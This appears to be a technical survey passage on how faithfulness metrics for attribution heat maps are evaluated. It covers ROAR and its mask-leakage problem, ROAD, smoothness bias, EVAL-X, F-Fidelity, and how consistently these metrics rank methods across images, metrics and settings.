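The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking and worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every share of pixels they erased, but their full results contain exceptions. With 10% erased, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets.

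Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the input, did not help integrated gradients, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else. Squaring the scores without averaging beat the random ranking only slightly, so squaring alone doesn't explain the gain. Hooker and colleagues leave the explanation to future work, but they noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to erase whole objects, whereas the other methods erased pixels scattered across the image.

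The reverse test, which gives the new networks only the top 10% of pixels in each ImageNet photograph, produces different results. Accuracy was 71.0% when guided backpropagation ranked the pixels, 63.6% with a random ranking and 53.4% with VarGrad on the gradient. Higher accuracy is better on this test, so guided backpropagation did better than the random ranking and VarGrad did worse. Most methods scored close together, and Hooker and colleagues prefer ROAR because it separates them more clearly. But a method that picks out the most important pixels ought to do reasonably well on both tests.

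### Judging the data instead of the model

Retraining also changes what the score measures, because the network tested in step 5 is not the one explained in step 2. The retrained network can use anything left in the images, including features the original network ignored.

A faithful attribution for the classifier that recognizes a husky only by the snow ranks the snow first. If we erase the snow from every husky photograph and train a new network, it can learn to recognize the dog instead. Accuracy then hardly falls, so the faithful attribution scores badly. An attribution that marked both the dog and the snow would score better, although the original network never used the dog.

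The same thing happens in the artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues use to support ROAR. It has 16 features of the form

$$x_i = \tfrac{1}{10}a_i z + d_i\eta + \tfrac{1}{10}\epsilon,$$

where the label is the sign of $z$, $\eta$ is a large disturbance common to all the features, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The coefficient $a_i$ is zero for twelve of the features, so only four carry any signal about the label. Hooker and colleagues treat a ranking that puts the other twelve first as the worst possible. Without retraining, erasing those twelve made a linear model's accuracy fall quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone, and they conclude that ROAR correctly exposes the bad ranking.

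But a linear model fitted to all 16 features does use the other twelve. They measure the disturbance, and the model subtracts it from the four features that contain the signal. Without them, the disturbance swamps the signal, so the fall in accuracy without retraining reflects the original model's dependence on them. A retrained model can instead cancel the disturbance by comparing the four remaining features with one another. ROAR's score correctly shows that the twelve features contain no information about the label, but it is misleading as a measure of faithfulness to the original model. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguished explanations that are true to the model from those that are true to the data.

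Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one being explained. They argue that if accuracy falls, the erased pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This is plausible if both networks learn to use the same evidence, but ROAR does not check whether they do.

They also acknowledge that if two regions carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, so a method gets no credit for correctly ranking only one of them. To address this, they test removing several different fractions of the features and look for a sudden drop in accuracy. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, go further with a version for text called Recursive ROAR. They mask some of the top-ranked words, retrain the model, and rank the remaining words again before masking more, so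 that the new ranking can account for the words already missing. They compared four attribution methods on eight datasets and found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. If so, the poor results of gradient methods on photographs may not hold for text.

### The shape of the erased region

It is odd that reputable methods do worse than chance, even in a test of the data. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. In step 3, the attribution determines which pixels are replaced with the mean color, so the outline of the erased region depends on the image. A new network can learn to classify the image from that outline.

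Their simplest example is a task with two classes, an object on the left of the image or an object on the right. A sensible attribution marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with a flat patch. The patch's position still reveals the class, so the retrained network classifies every image correctly. Accuracy doesn't fall, and the attribution gets the worst possible score.

Rong and colleagues make this precise with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable tells us about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the erased pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Then

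$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side largely determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the surviving pixel values, which is what ROAR is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If the mask is visible in the altered image, the third term is zero, and all the class information in the mask counts towards the new network's accuracy.

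Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also trained a small network to guess which pixels had been filled with the mean color, and it made almost no mistakes. So the masks carry a lot of information about the class, and a network can easily detect them when the removed pixels are filled with the mean color.

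Their ROAR results for the same attribution fit this account. The new network's accuracy was 74.9% with 10% of the pixels erased and 75.0% with half erased. If the network relied mainly on the values of the remaining pixels, erasing five times as many should have lowered its accuracy.

Leakage may also explain why guided backpropagation did badly on ROAR and well on the reverse test. In both tests, a mask that traces the object raises the new network's accuracy, which hurts the method's score on ROAR but helps it on the reverse test. Hooker and colleagues did not measure leakage, so this is only a likely explanation.

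### ROAD: hiding the mask and skipping the retraining

If the mask causes the trouble, it helps to use a fill that the network can't easily spot. The method that Rong and colleagues propose, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), sets each erased pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbors:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbors}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbors}).$$

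The weights add up to one. Erased pixels often border each other, so the equations have to be solved together, but this is fast because each involves only a few pixels. Rong and colleagues then add a little random noise, since a network could otherwise learn to recognize pixels that are exact averages. A generative network hid the mask even better in their tests, but it needed its own training, sometimes added new patterns to the objects, and left artifacts when most of the image was missing.

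They compared the two fills on CIFAR-10 using eight attribution methods. The table gives the rank correlation between the methods' rankings under two versions of the test.

| Versions compared | Mean color | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most-important-first and least-important-first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most-important-first and least-important-first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
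| With and without retraining, most-important-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least-important-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the mean color, the two removal orders produced unrelated rankings of the methods. SmoothGrad on integrated gradients, for instance, was the best of four related methods when the least important pixels were removed first and the worst when the most important were removed first. With the linear fill, it was the best in both orders.

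Based on the last two rows, Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining in their method, ROAD. Scoring one attribution method then took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR on the same hardware. Without retraining, ROAD also tests the network that the attribution explains, unlike ROAR.

The two versions, with and without retraining, rank the methods in the same order but give different accuracies. For SmoothGrad on integrated gradients, with half the pixels filled in linearly, the original network classified 45.6% of the images correctly and a retrained one 67.5%. The original network therefore fails to use much of the information left in these images, perhaps because they still differ from the images it was trained on. The gain in consistency was also smaller on the larger photographs of Food-101. There, the linear fill made the two removal orders agree more when the network was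 retrained, but slightly less when it was not, as in ROAD. The methods' curves lay close together on that dataset, so small differences could change their order.

### A better score from a worse attribution

In both tests, the attribution still determines the shape of the removed region. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a workshop paper first posted in 2023, show that this is enough to stop the score from tracking faithfulness. They study the effect of processing a finished heat map, for example by blurring it, without using the image or the network.

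Such processing can't add information about the network. In their notation, $Z$ stands for the network and the attribution method, $A$ for the original map and $\tilde A$ for the processed one, and for any given image $X$

$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X).$$

This is a case of the data processing inequality from information theory. If a metric measures how much information a map contains about the network, this kind of processing shouldn't improve the score.

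They prove that it can, using an input of two bits. The bits are independent, each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label equals the first bit. Suppose one model relies on the first bit and another relies on the second. The attribution correctly gives $(2,1)$ for the first model and $(1,2)$ for the second. ROAR erases the top-ranked bit and trains a new model on what is left.

The processing step replaces both scores with their sum, then subtracts a small amount $\varepsilon$ from the second. The scores always add up to 3, so the result is $(3, 3-\varepsilon)$ whichever model we started with. The first bit always ranks first, and the processed scores contain no information about the model.

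| Model being explained | Bit erased, original attribution | New model's accuracy | Bit erased, processed attribution | New model's accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Relies on first bit | First | 50% | First | 50% |
| Relies on second bit | Second | 100% | First | 50% |

Averaged over the two models, accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, which is chance. An attribution that is the same for every model therefore gets the best possible ROAR score, while one that is correct for both models scores worse. The whole improvement comes from the model that relies on the second bit, for which the processed attribution is wrong.

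The example shows that processing can improve the score, but not that it usually does. The processing rule happens to favor the bit that determines the label. A rule that always favored the second bit would destroy just as much information and make the score worse. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary processing improves scores on photographs.

### Why smooth maps do well

Song and colleagues first compared two ways of erasing pixels at random from CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One erases scattered pixels and the other erases a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither uses the network to choose what to erase. The table gives the accuracy of networks retrained on the altered photographs.

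| Share erased | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Yeh and colleagues removed squares because erasing scattered pixels loses little information, and the gap supports their reasoning. An attribution that highlights compact regions therefore has an advantage over one that highlights scattered pixels, regardless of whether either is right about the network.

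They then smoothed real heat maps, either with a light Gaussian blur or by replacing each score with the largest in its three-by-three neighborhood. They tested nine kinds of map on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with 10%, 30% and 50% of the pixels erased. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons, and taking the largest score improved it in 74. The ROAD score improved in 78 and 76 comparisons, respectively, so ROAD's fill, which hides the mask, evidently doesn't remove the advantage of erasing a compact region.

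Some of these improvements were small, and the 81 comparisons share datasets and methods, so they aren't independent. Grad-CAM gave mixed results, probably because its maps are already coarse and blurring changes them little. But even without any processing, smoother masks went with better scores. Song and colleagues measured the roughness of each method's masks by adding up the differences between neighboring pixels. A linear fit between roughness and ROAR accuracy explained 82% to 95% of the variation between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels erased.

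*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) contains an earlier hint of this. Its attribution method, InputIBA, did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps. Smoothing the InputIBA maps brought their score level with the other two.

This makes the strongest result of Hooker and colleagues harder to interpret. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat a random ranking by 50 percentage points on ImageNet, but they seemed to erase whole objects, while the random ranking erased scattered pixels. The controls did not include a random rectangle, which would have been a harder baseline to beat. The two methods may well find the pixels the network relies on, but we can't tell from these scores how much of their lead comes from that and how much from the shape of the regions they erase.

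Retraining in ROAR thus lets the new network adapt to the fill color, but the layout of the erased pixels still affects the score and gives methods with smooth maps an advantage. Song and colleagues don't advise giving up ROAR or ROAD, but they recommend reporting the roughness of the maps next to the scores, so that readers can at least see when roughness and score are correlated.

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to erasing pixels at all. Suppose that two classes differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another. An attribution of $(1,2)$ matches the difference and $(2,1)$ doesn't, but both get the same score because a retrained network can tell the classes apart until both pixels are gone. If we described the same images in rotated coordinates, with the whole difference along one axis, erasing a single coordinate would be enough. GOAR avoids this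 dependence on coordinates by treating the attribution as a direction and subtracting it from the image. A diffusion model then turns the result back into a natural-looking image before retraining. This suits gradients, which are directions, but it is less clear what subtracting Shapley values from an image means. GOAR still tests a new network, so the husky problem remains.

### Training once, on random masks

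ROAR trains new networks for each attribution method, on inputs masked according to that method's attributions. Several later designs train a network only once, on randomly masked inputs, and use it to evaluate every attribution method. Because a random mask is independent of the class, the network can't learn to predict the class from the mask.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) developed this design in response to a failure of L2X, an explanation method that trains two networks together. One selects the important pixels of an image, and the other classifies the image from those pixels alone. On MNIST digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while selecting a single pixel. One pixel can't show which digit an image contains. The selecting network had recognized the digit and passed the answer through its choice of pixel, for instance by always picking the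 same spot for a 7. ROAR would not catch this, because a network retrained on the selections could learn the same code.

Jethani and colleagues' evaluation method, EVAL-X, trains a separate network on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being hidden. The network then classifies images from the pixels that an explanation method selects. L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about as accurate as guessing among ten digits. INVASE, a similar method, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. REAL-X, their own explanation method, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

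REAL-X has an advantage here because it trains its own classifier on the same kind of random masks as EVAL-X, which is another mild case of matched removal. Two radiologists who compared the selections on 50 chest X-rays also preferred REAL-X, but they judged whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, not what a network had used.

The test masks can also differ from the training masks. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and hiding each with 50% probability leaves about 392 visible, and hardly ever fewer than 340. The EVAL-X network almost never saw an image with one visible pixel during training, so L2X's 11.4% comes from out-of-distribution inputs. The exact figure therefore means little, though the conclusion about L2X is surely right.

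The main objection to ROAR also applies to EVAL-X. Its network estimates how well a set of pixels predicts the label in the data, and it may rely on different evidence than the network being explained uses.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, stay closer to the original. They start from the trained network and fine-tune a copy, which means training it a little further, on inputs with a random share of the features hidden. The share never exceeds a limit $\beta$. The test obeys the same limit. If an attribution marks $s$ of the $d$ features as important, the test hides a random selection of

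$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta d)$$

of them, where $\alpha$ is a fraction the tester chooses. With 1,000 features, 400 of them marked, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it hides 100 of the 400 instead of 200. It averages over many such selections and compares the accuracy with that on intact inputs. A second score does the same with the unmarked features.

Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on versions of an attribution method degraded by increasing amounts of random change. A less degraded version should always rank higher, so the correct order is known. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than existing metrics on images, text and time series. The older metric without fine-tuning sometimes scored a completely random explanation above one that matched the known answer.

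This check is sensible, but random changes make a heat map rougher as well as less accurate, so a metric that simply scored smooth maps higher might also pass. Hiding a random selection of the marked pixels should weaken this bias, because it breaks up the compact regions. The limit also controls only how many features are hidden, not their location, which can be anywhere in the image during training but is always inside the marked region in the test.

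### Removing one patch at a time

The in-domain single deletion score tests a network on the same kind of altered images it was trained on. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divide each image into 16 square patches. They fine-tune the network on ImageNet with one random patch set to zero in half of the training images. At test time, they delete each patch in turn and record how far the logit of the correct class drops. They then sum the attribution scores within each patch and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the drops in the logit. The score is this correlation averaged over all test images, so higher is better and 1 is perfect.

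Every test image is either intact or missing one patch, as in training. The attribution does not affect what is deleted, so neither the leakage nor the advantage of erasing a compact region can arise.

Hesse and colleagues show that the fine-tuned network is still much like the original. For ResNet-50, fine-tuning raised accuracy slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. The probability that the two versions gave to the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. Their Grad-CAM maps were also far more alike than those of the ResNet-50 and the VGG-16. However, on images missing the patch whose removal hurt most, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.0%. Fine-tuning is meant to change how the network responds to a missing patch, which is also what the metric measures. The score therefore describes a network that is similar to the original overall but differs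 from it most in the behavior being tested.

They compared 23 attribution methods. For ResNet-50, integrated gradients with a baseline of random values did best among the general-purpose methods, but scored only 0.25. It beat integrated gradients with a zero baseline even though the metric sets patches to zero, so matching the method's baseline to the metric's gave no advantage here. RISE, however, did better with black than with random values. Applying SmoothGrad made scores worse.

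Changing the fill had little effect on the ranking of methods once the network had been fine-tuned with that fill. Hesse and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning and the test with random values and with a heavy blur, and the resulting rankings had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking under zeros. These rankings were much more stable than the deletion rankings of Picard and colleagues, though the fill also has less effect in a test that never removes more than one patch.

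The methods ranked similarly with and without fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two orders. Grad-CAM and its relatives led before fine-tuning, but integrated gradients with random baselines ranked above them after it.

The design achieves a clean match but limits what the test can measure. It can't detect that two patches are redundant because it never removes both, so an attribution that gave high scores to both birds in the photograph of two goldfinches could be marked down. The test also can't show where within a patch the important pixels are. With 64 smaller patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to separate well.

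Occlusion is bound to score best on this metric if it uses the same 16 patches and the fine-tuned network, just as it is on the single-word test that Zhou and Shah discuss. Hesse and colleagues reply that any explanation simpler than the network must approximate it, and that no single approximation is correct. That is fair, but it means that the choice of perturbation, as with some other metrics, must be justified on grounds outside the metric.

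BagNet-33, a network that classifies an image by adding up evidence from many small regions, got the highest score, 0.797, with its own explanation. Hesse and colleagues see this as a reason to develop networks that are easier to explain. The score also reflects how well such a network suits the test, because when a network adds up separate pieces of evidence, deleting one patch reveals nearly everything about that patch's role. Among ordinary ResNets, scores fell as the networks got deeper, possibly because deeper networks combine patches in ways that a list of 16 numbers can't describe.

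### Language models that are used to missing words

To avoid testing a substitute model, one can train the model from the start to handle missing features and then use that same model in practice. Hase, Xie and Bansal propose this for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*.

Hooker and colleagues give the usual reason for worrying about out-of-distribution inputs: without retraining, we can't tell whether a fall in accuracy comes from lost information or from unfamiliar inputs. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such ambiguity for a particular trained model, because its output changed when the features were replaced. They add that a model trained on such altered inputs would be a different model.

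Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to describe what the model learned from data, but an explanation based on unfamiliar inputs partly describes accidents such as the random starting weights. Suppose a language model is trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain its output for "superb", we replace the word with a mask token and record the change in output. The mask token never appeared in training for this task, so the model's output for it depends on those accidents.

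The remedy, called counterfactual training, adds a second copy of every text to the training data. Each copy keeps the original label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. It also made the models much less sensitive to random word removal, with improvements of up to 22.9 points, and nearly eliminated the differences between the word-removal methods compared.

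The training changed the faithfulness scores a great deal. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best explanations from a random search had a comprehensiveness of 56 points for ordinary models and 32 for the specially trained ones (higher is better). Hase and colleagues warn against concluding that ordinary models are easier to explain, because strange altered inputs make it easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence towards 0 or 1, whether or not the model had learned to rely on those words.

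*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach. It fine-tunes language models on data in which half of the examples have anywhere from none to all of their words masked, and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. The test then follows Recursive ROAR without the retraining. It masks some of the top-ranked words, ranks the remaining words again and repeats until every word is masked, comparing the model's performance with its performance when words are masked at random. At each step, a statistical test checks that the masked text still resembles the training data, which is an untested assumption in the other designs.

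In both cases the score comes from the model in use, so the objection to ROAR and EVAL-X doesn't apply. However, someone has to choose this approach before the model is deployed. An auditor who receives a finished classifier can fine-tune it and test the result, but would then be explaining a related model instead of the original. Random masks also seldom remove a compact, meaningful part of an input, so even a model trained on them may not have seen some of the kinds of gaps that an attribution creates.

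## How consistent the metrics are across images, metrics and repeated runs

Whichever network we test, a faithfulness score helps us choose an attribution method only if it gives roughly the same answer under similar conditions. Scores can be inconsistent in four ways:

- **Between images:** one metric ranks the attribution methods differently on different photographs.
- **Between metrics:** deletion and insertion, for example, put the same methods in different orders.
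- **Between settings:** the order changes with the replacement color, the number of pixels removed or some other detail of one metric.
- **Between repeated runs:** the same test on the same images gives a different score the next time.

Repeated runs differ only if something in the test is random, such as added noise, a sample of masks or the starting weights of a retrained network. Deletion gives the same score every time if the network, attribution and baseline are fixed. Researchers who call these metrics unreliable therefore usually mean that results vary across images, metrics or settings.

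Psychologists, who also test for traits they can't observe directly, call a test reliable if its results are consistent and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) points out that a test must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Researchers can't directly check whether a faithfulness metric is valid without knowing the correct attributions, but they can measure its reliability without them.

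### Agreement between images

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied these ideas to a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper scored attributions for all 10,000 test images from four methods: the size of the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives no negative scores). It also scored an edge detector as a control.

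Their main metric was the AOPC, the average fall in output as pixels are removed. They removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most important, where a large fall is good, or the least important, where a small fall is good. They also used the correlation proposed by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which compares each pixel's score with the fall in output when only that pixel changes. To save time, they calculated it from 100 randomly chosen pixels, the same ones in every image. They replaced removed pixels with either the dataset's mean color or a random color.

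To measure agreement, Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a judge that ranks the attribution methods. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between judges:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the judges' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image produces the same ranking, about 0 if the rankings are no more alike than random ones, and negative if they disagree systematically. An alpha of 0.48 means the images' rankings disagree 52% as much as random rankings would. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable.

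| Metric | Mean color, with edge detector | Random colors, with edge detector | Mean color, without edge detector | Random colors, without edge detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Most important first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Most important first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Least important first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
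| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha, 0.48, is well below 0.65. It is partly due to the edge detector, which kept roughly the same rank from image to image. Without the edge detector, alpha drops to 0.37. The single-pixel correlation never exceeds 0.18. Removing more pixels raised agreement in every column.

Alpha can be low even when a metric is accurate. In a psychological test, the judges assess the same person, but here each image has its own heat maps. If DeepSHAP explains some predictions better and the gradient explains others better, a perfect metric would rank them differently on different images, and alpha would be low. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect and warn against generalizing from one network and one dataset. Their results show that these metrics can be unreliable, and they advise users to repeat the checks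 on their own models and data.

Gevaert and colleagues measured alpha on eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. Alpha was again low for most metrics. It was usually highest on the two simplest datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing), but did not fall steadily as images got larger. Hardly any metric was more consistent than the others on every dataset.

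Averages over many images can hide this disagreement. Tomsett and colleagues found that the confidence intervals for the average scores were so narrow that they were barely visible on a graph, although scores varied widely from image to image. Suppose that method A beats method B by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across images. With 10,000 images, the standard error of the average difference is $0.2/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.002$. A's lead is ten times that, so it is almost certainly real. But if the differences follow a normal distribution, A beats B on only about 54% of the images. The average is a sound reason to prefer A for a large collection, but it barely helps predict which method will score better on a single image.

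For this reason, Gevaert and colleagues recommend reporting how often one method scores better than another. They compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which needs less computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better on 60% to 80% of images by most metrics. On MNIST, it scored worse on most images by almost every metric.

Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tried to raise alpha by changing how they trained the network. They used ResNet-50s on five collections of photographs and medical images, and ranked 12 attribution methods with eight metrics on 100 to 200 images from each collection. They tried adding three things to the training:

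- images masked or blurred in the same ways as in the metrics
- images with small adversarial changes
- focal loss, a training objective that discourages overconfidence

All three together raised alpha by 0.083 on average. Masked images and focal loss alone raised it by 0.067, but the effect varied widely between metrics. On photographs of cars, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for a metric that masks the highlighted regions, and fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for one that masks everything else.

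They also estimated the share of images needed to find the same winning method with 95% probability. After training with masked images and focal loss, this share fell from 47% to 29% for a group of methods that included Grad-CAM. For a group that included occlusion and RISE, it rose from 70% to 76%, even though agreement between images (alpha) had increased by 0.11. The new training also produces a different network, which was slightly less accurate on intact bird photographs (73.9% against 76.6%), so the improved alpha doesn't apply to attributions for a network already trained in the ordinary way.

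### Agreement between metrics

Tomsett and colleagues found that the attribution methods ranked in nearly opposite order depending on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first. When they removed the most important first, gradient times input did best under mean replacement and DeepSHAP did best under random colors. When they removed the least important first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, DeepSHAP came third and gradient times input came last, with either replacement.

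An edge detector doesn't use any information about the network, but it did well on least-important-first removal because it gives low scores to large areas of uniform color, such as sky. These areas are removed first, and painting them with the mean color removes little that helps to identify the object. Most-important-first removal starts with the edges, where the mean color changes the contrast but leaves the outlines visible. Random colors destroy edges more thoroughly, and when Tomsett and colleagues used them, both the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did better on most-important-first removal.

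Negative scores also contributed to the reversal. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class, and least-important-first removal starts with the most negative pixels, not those closest to zero. Removing evidence against a class should raise the output, but for 59% of the test images the output was already above 0.99 and could hardly rise. Both methods did worse than a random ranking on the full test set but better than random on the 1,600 images where the output was at most 0.8. A method's rank among the methods can therefore depend on how confident the network is as well as how good the attribution is.

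Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics' scores across images, separately for each attribution method:

| Metrics compared | Gradient | Gradient times input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Single-pixel correlation and most-important-first | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel correlation and least-important-first | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
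| Most-important-first and least-important-first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Most-important-first, random colors and mean color | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

A low least-important-first score is good, so the negative values in the second row indicate weak agreement. The positive values in the third row indicate conflict. DeepSHAP tends to score badly in one removal order on the images where it scores well in the other.

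Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the metrics are not measuring the same thing. That may be true, but differences between images could also produce the conflict. If the network's output for an image falls easily, it falls a lot in both removal orders, which gives a good score when the most important pixels are removed first and a bad score when the least important are. The scores for frogs fit this explanation, since they were generally better than those for other classes in the first order and worse in the second.

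In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) found a similar conflict between insertion and deletion. They tested eight attribution methods on ImageNet photographs and reversed scores where necessary so that higher always meant better. For a ResNet-50, the correlation between the two metrics ranged from −0.64 to −0.72, depending on the attribution method. They infer that insertion and deletion reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation.

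Differences between images may again account for much of this. Vandersmissen and Oramas measured the output for the correct label even when the network predicted another one, and ResNet-50 classified only 75.6% of the images correctly. If the network gives the correct label a low probability for the unaltered image, the output tends to stay low throughout both tests. The image then gets a good deletion score and a bad insertion score regardless of the attribution.

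Two metrics can be strongly correlated across images and still rank the attribution methods differently. Gevaert and colleagues found strong negative correlations between the two removal orders and suggest that testers could save time by measuring only one. But Tomsett and colleagues' experiment shows that the two orders can favor different methods, so leaving one out could change which method scores best.

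The methods' average scores show the disagreement more directly. Gomez and colleagues scored six kinds of heat map on four metrics, and a different method came first on each. Grad-CAM++ was best on deletion and Score-CAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, was best on insertion. The other two metrics correlate a region's score with the change in output when the test removes or restores that region. RISE was best on the removal version, with a correlation of 0.57 against 0.36 for the runner-up, although it came fourth on deletion. Ablation-CAM was best on the restoration version, but this means little because all six methods had slightly negative correlations there.

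Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) give a smaller example in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. They compared three ways of explaining a network that classifies handwritten digits pasted onto photographs: the gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The gradient ranked first or last depending on the faithfulness metric.

Some of these disagreements come from the texture of the heat maps. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, insertion scores improved markedly and deletion scores got slightly worse. SmoothGrad's ROAD score fell from 0.447 to 0.185 (lower is better), which moved it from last to third among the eight methods.

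### Agreement between settings, networks and datasets

Different settings of one metric seem to agree much better than different metrics do. When Vandersmissen and Oramas varied the replacement and removed either single pixels or 9-by-9 squares, the correlations between settings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 for deletion and from 0.78 to 0.95 for insertion. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 between three replacements for most-important-first deletion. For insertion, the correlation was 0.89 between the mean color and blurring, but only 0.54 between the mean color and random values.

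These figures are hard to square with the 17 and 23 different rankings that Blücher and colleagues found over 40 setups. But Gevaert and colleagues, like Tomsett and colleagues, calculate the correlations across images for one attribution method at a time. A high value means that two settings give good scores to the same images, and the order of the methods can still change. Suppose that two methods get these deletion scores, where lower is better:

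| Method and replacement | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Method A, mean color | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Method B, mean color | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Method A, blur | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Method B, blur | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Each method's scores with mean color and with blur have a correlation of exactly 1 across the photographs, but method A ranks first on every photograph with mean color, and method B ranks first on every photograph with blur. Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that settings have only a limited effect on how explanations rank, but correlations across images can't show that this holds for the ranking of methods.

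In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight attribution methods in 26 cases, each a combination of a convolutional network, an image dataset and a removal order, and then compared the rankings. The correlation between two rankings exceeded 0.8, their threshold for a strong correlation, in only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks, 5 of 18 between datasets and none of 9 between the two removal orders. Both strong correlations between networks involved the same two networks on photographs of food.

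The ranking of attribution methods can legitimately change with the network or dataset, because a method may suit one network better than another. Changes in ranking between removal orders are more troubling, because the network, images and attributions stay the same.

Duan and colleagues also tested ROAD's noisy linear fill in both removal orders on two networks, each trained on a different dataset. Again, no two rankings were strongly correlated. They conclude that ROAD does no better than simple removal across varied networks and datasets. This contradicts Rong and colleagues less than it seems to, because even the agreement of about 0.6 that Rong and colleagues reported between removal orders is below Duan and colleagues' threshold for a strong correlation.

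### Repeated runs

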